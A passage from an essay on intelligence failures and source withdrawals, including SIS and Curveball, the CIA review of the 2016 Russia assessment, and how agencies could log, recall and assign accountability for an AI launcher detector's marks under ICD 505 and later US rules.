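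| Jack Straw, foreign secretary | 8 September 2003, when SIS asked to show the committee the reports; his office had the notice in July |
| Geoff Hoon, defence secretary | Through the Butler Review in 2004; his office also had the notice in July |
| Tony Blair, prime minister | Through the Butler Review in 2004; SIS did not send his office the notice |
| Gordon Brown, chancellor | Unknown; SIS did not send his office the notice, though it had sent the second report there |

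The parliamentary committee's report of September 2003 supported the dossier's use of the sensitive intelligence and did not mention the withdrawal. On 30 July, the day after the notice, Dearlove wrote to Blair that he was confident the pre-war intelligence picture would prove correct.

An SIS officer told the Inquiry that withdrawal notices "are not the sort of thing ministers get up early to read". He thought whoever sent this one had assumed Blair's office wouldn't be interested, and he called it a mistake, not a conspiracy. He may be right, but SIS had briefed Blair on the first report within a day, and at least six months passed before Blair heard that it was worthless.

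The government accepted Butler's conclusions. According to the UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), DIS and SIS agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people when necessary, and other agencies adopted it too. SIS appointed a senior officer to oversee full-time the quality of its reporting and the evaluation of sources. The agencies standardised the terms they use to describe sources, and the staff who draft national assessments gained a team to challenge them. DIS civilians got a formal channel for dissent, which would have given Jones a place to complain, but he would still have needed the new procedure to read the report.

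### One clause about Putin

On 6 December 2016 President Barack Obama ordered a full assessment of Russian activity around that year's election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, concluded that Vladimir Putin had tried to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that he had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win.

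In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered the agency's analysts to review how that judgment was reached. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, dated 26 June 2025, traces it largely to one highly classified report. The agency had collected the information in July 2016, but John Brennan, then its director, had tightly restricted access. The CIA's drafters had seen the report as members of a small group Brennan had set up. Most of the people who had to check their draft first saw the report on 19 December, at the only meeting to go through the text line by line. The draft entered final review the next day.

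A key clause in the report was ambiguous, and a senior operations officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the report had represented the clause accurately, and that the drafters' interpretation fitted it best. They did not dispute the report's quality or credibility, but thought the drafters should probably have been clearer about the uncertainty over how the information on Putin's intentions was acquired.

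The reviewers also thought the CIA and FBI were unjustified in attaching "high confidence" to the judgment. According to the assessment, high confidence generally requires good information from multiple sources. Without the restricted report, the judgment rested on the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and on the reasoning that whatever hurt one of two candidates helped the other. The drafters had also left out some credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent. The reviewers agreed with the NSA, which had chosen "moderate confidence". They advised lower confidence for any judgment that depends on a single source, so by their standard a good detector's mark would not support high confidence by itself either.

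Secrecy was only part of the problem. The drafters had less than a week to write, and agency heads, who were unusually involved, insisted on an annex summarising the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump, over the objections of the drafters and senior CIA managers. But the restrictions meant that some important analysts could see only parts of the draft, and two agencies that would normally have contributed were shut out. More than 200 officials later received the most highly classified version, so it is hard to see why a few more analysts could not have checked the evidence earlier.

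Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee went further than the CIA's reviewers and attacked the restricted report itself as too unclear to support the assessment's judgment. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in a bipartisan 2020 report, found the assessment's methods sound and the agencies' different confidence levels justified. Supporters of the assessment can point out that Ratcliffe worked for the president whose election was at issue, but his reviewers' work is hard to dismiss as purely political because they called the overall assessment defensible and much of its work robust.

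In the British case, secrecy stopped the people who might have exposed a false report from checking it. The American report may well have been good, but secrecy still left too little time to argue about what it meant.

### The CIA's promise to tell analysts more

After the Iraq war, the CIA decided that its analysts needed to know more about sources. Jami Miscik, who headed its analytic directorate, said in an internal speech on 11 February 2004 that an agency review had found several occasions when analysts thought multiple sources had confirmed information about Iraqi weapons that came from only one. The Iraq Inquiry, citing press reports, notes that George Tenet, the agency's director, had ordered an end to the long-standing practice of withholding details about agents from analysts. Operations officers were to disclose more about sources' identities and possible motives.

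*Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures* (Jehl, 2004) reported that analysts had generally not known that much of the information came from defectors linked to exile groups, which wanted the United States to invade. Tenet gave his subordinates 30 days to find a permanent solution. Four months later, the agency still had no plan in place, according to the security news site OODA Loop (2004).

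The exiles' role was smaller than the news suggested. The CIA's later investigations, which the WMD Commission summarised in *Case Study*, found that sources linked to the main exile group had very little effect on the prewar assessments, and found no sign that the group had coached Curveball. Telling analysts about the group would not have exposed him, but knowing which reports shared a source would have helped them spot false confirmations.

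A service can do this without revealing names by giving each agent a number that stays the same in every report. But a spy who steals thirty of the clerk's reports, all under one number, might work out from their contents which office she works in. It may be safer to let analysts ask a reports officer whether two reports have the same source. In 2025 the CIA's reviewers were still recommending that analysts get the details they need to understand the limits of their sources.

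### Clearing an expert to check a detector

If the clerk's service doubts her report, it can clear one more person to read her file. That person can learn her name, her friend's name and the number of the movement order, and look for a reason to disbelieve the story. The imagery agency can also clear an expert to see the mark at Varn, the test results, the training images and the model itself. But the expert won't learn why the model drew the box, because nobody knows.

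Clearance is still useful, since an expert can spot a problem with a claim without knowing how anyone reached it. A missile engineer might see that the track into the wood is too narrow for a launcher to turn. The forester might know that a timber company has been cutting trees there since January. If the agency can't show the forester its own picture, it may be able to buy a similar one from a commercial satellite company.

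Ordinary secrecy can also hinder checking. An agency may classify a detector's error rates so highly that the analyst never learns how badly it did in woods. Somebody has that information, as SIS had the report that Jones wanted, so an inquiry could reasonably ask why no expert had seen it, whether or not anyone could explain the mark.

### When a recall goes missing

An intelligence service that discovers a source has fabricated reports usually issues a notice to warn readers. To be effective, the notice has to cover every report from that source and every assessment that used those reports, and it has to reach everyone who read the assessments.

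In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission examined a source, introduced by an exile group, whose report had seemed to support Curveball's until the Defense HUMINT Service declared him a fabricator in May 2002. The service issued a notice about him but did not recall his report or attach the notice to the electronic copy. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his, although nothing in the text made that obvious.

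Several months later, analysts began to use the report again. It contributed to the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 and to Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations in February 2003. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended meetings on 2 and 3 February to check the speech. He said nothing, because he did not realise that the information came from the man in the notice.

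The service later began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. In 2005, though, the Commission found that the agencies still could not electronically trace which sources their assessments and briefings had relied on. Withdrawals can also be slow. The CIA recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004, but SIS did not withdraw its own until 29 September.

Suppose the clerk turns out to have invented her report about Varn. Her service withdraws report H-0417 and searches for every assessment with that number in its endnotes. It sends a correction to the readers of each one and asks them to confirm receipt. An analyst must then recalculate the estimates. Her report, with a likelihood ratio of 9, and the detector's mark, with a ratio of 9.2, had together raised the chance of launchers from 10 percent to about 90 percent. Without her report, the chance falls to about 51 percent.

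But if an operator lowered the detector's threshold because of her report, the mark is suspect too. A search for her report number wouldn't find this, because the detection record doesn't mention her. The agency would need a record of who changed the threshold and why.

Withdrawing a report doesn't show that its claim was false. If the clerk knew nothing about the launchers and made up a story at random, her report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the analyst should return to the estimate without it, not to a lower one. SIS said similarly in its July 2003 notice that discrediting the source did "not necessarily invalidate" the content, some of which agreed with other reports. That was logically correct, but it made it easier for readers to keep believing the story. SIS could have added that the withdrawn reports were no longer a reason to believe it.

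### Recalling detections by version

An agency can trace a detector's marks more easily if it keeps the right records. Suppose the imagery agency learns that version 3.2 marks stacked timber as launchers. Its log lists 60,000 marks by that version, 2,400 of them in woods, and analysts cited 150 of the 2,400 in assessments. The agency runs a corrected version on the images with those 2,400 marks, and 700 of the marks disappear, including 40 that analysts had cited. The analysts can start their review with those 40. A missing mark is a good reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that the site was empty, since the corrected version may miss some real launchers.

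A service can't do this with a human source, because it can't repeat the clerk's lunches with a more honest person in her place. Once it decides she is a fabricator, it has to doubt everything she has reported. The agency can, however, limit its recall to marks made in conditions where the detector fails, and keep the marks on open roads.

For each detection, the log has to include the detector's version, the image, the score, the threshold and the intelligence products that used the detection. It also has to include searches that found nothing. Suppose version 3.2 misses launchers under a new camouflage net. An analyst may have told a general that a road was clear because the detector marked nothing there. That assessment has no detection number to search for, so the agency can find it only if it recorded which images the detector had examined and who relied on the result. Copies are also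 hard to trace, because a detection pasted into a slide loses its link to the log.

The agency also has to decide how many errors should trigger a recall. A service withdraws a fabricator's reports because the person lied, but every working detector makes some false marks. Version 3.2 marked 3 percent of empty sites in its tests, so people who check 200 empty sites in the field should expect about six false marks. If the true rate is 3 percent, they would find 14 or more less than once in 200 such rounds of checks, so that result would justify at least a warning to readers. The agency should choose the number in advance, because the office that promoted the detector may otherwise find reasons to wait, much as the SIS officer worried about causing scepticism.

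### Who answers for the mark

In July 2020 ODNI published a framework for the ethical use of AI in intelligence. Ben Huebner, then ODNI's chief civil liberties officer, imagined a cabinet member asking a briefer how the agencies knew something. In C4ISRNET's *Intelligence community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence* (2020), he ruled out the reply that "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us" because he thought it inconsistent with what intelligence is.

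For the unexplained mark at Varn, though, that reply would be partly true. The briefer could improve it with the detector's record in woods and the results of other checks. No one can answer for every step, but the agency can name a person for most of them.

| Question | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| Are the error rates in the descriptor correct? | The head of the model-testing team |
| Does the accreditation cover wooded sites? | The accreditors |
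| Did anyone change the threshold for Varn? | The operator |
| Does the assessment give the mark the right weight? | The analyst who signs it |
| Is the evidence strong enough for an air strike? | The minister |
| What in the image produced the mark? | Nobody can at present |

If only the analyst signs, he or she must answer for faults that he or she had no means of finding, and everyone else has less reason to look for them. Collectors and analysts left such a gap in the checking of Curveball's reports. Separate signatures make it harder for each office to assume that another has done the checking.

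McMahon wants to write the analyst's responsibility into Directive 203, ODNI's analytic standards. The proposed addition to its section on objectivity would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon was responding partly to studies in which office workers let AI tools substitute for their own judgment.

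The amendment would do little about the launcher detector. It applies to generative AI, and McMahon deliberately limited it to analysts' own judgments, leaving out the large volumes of data that other models may already have processed. As McMahon acknowledges, an analyst may not even know that a model produced a finding. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe their "methodologies", which could include the use of AI, but analysts can't report the use of a model they don't know about.

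McMahon also proposes a standing working group on AI and analytic standards, and a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. One committee would devise scenarios in which agencies use AI to assess a crisis, and another would examine how the AI could contribute to an intelligence failure. For Varn, the committees might imagine an air strike on a timber yard and trace how an unexplained mark became a target.

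In June 2026 an article in the CIA's professional journal proposed that analysts separate AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. It also proposed that agencies use several models alongside human judgment, protect formal dissent, train analysts in AI's limits, and keep audit logs for investigating mistakes. These were the author's views, not CIA policy.

The proposal on logs is the most useful for a detector, which has no prompt to describe. Describing prompts may also become impractical when language models work as agents and exchange thousands of messages on one task. An agency could keep those messages in a searchable log and briefly tell readers what the system did.

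### The American rules in 2026

The main official rule on AI in American intelligence is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect that January. Under it, staff remain responsible and accountable for any analysis, decision or outcome they base on AI. They must be able to review, challenge and reject the AI's findings "when appropriate". ODNI doesn't directly require anyone to be able to explain a particular output, though it tells agencies to follow ethics guidance that encourages explanation.

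Several of the directive's requirements would help with recalls. Agencies must track where each model came from, enter it in a central registry once ODNI has designated one, and audit it periodically. They must keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. If a planned change to a model could seriously harm another agency's work, they must give at least 30 days' notice.

Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. But they can omit this notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. CIA officers in the Ames years left out warnings about controlled sources partly because they feared that readers would ignore valuable reports. An agency worried that readers would distrust AI might be tempted to use these exceptions for the same reason. It could reduce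 this risk by recording each use and having an outside office review it.

Part of the directive's legal basis no longer exists. The directive relied on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024, for its impact assessments and minimum practices for managing risk. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov, he also rescinded the guidance associated with the old one. The status of the directive's risk practices is therefore unclear. Its clauses on accountability, auditing and the registry do not depend on Biden's memorandum, and ODNI still included the directive on its official list in July.

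Some requirements are also in federal law, which a president can't repeal by memorandum. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m* summarises the law as requiring intelligence agencies' AI policies to cover audit documentation, testing, and the tracking of linked systems when a model changes. This tracking would matter if a language model wrote up the launcher detector's marks, because a new version of the detector could change the write-ups too.

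Trump's memorandum directs officials to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it also gives the defence department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review their purchasing so that they can adopt advanced models quickly. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports civil liberties only in words.

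Ratcliffe has argued that waiting also carries risks. He said that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the CIA has to move fast (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). To correct mistakes as it goes, the agency will need logs good enough to find every assessment that a faulty model has affected.
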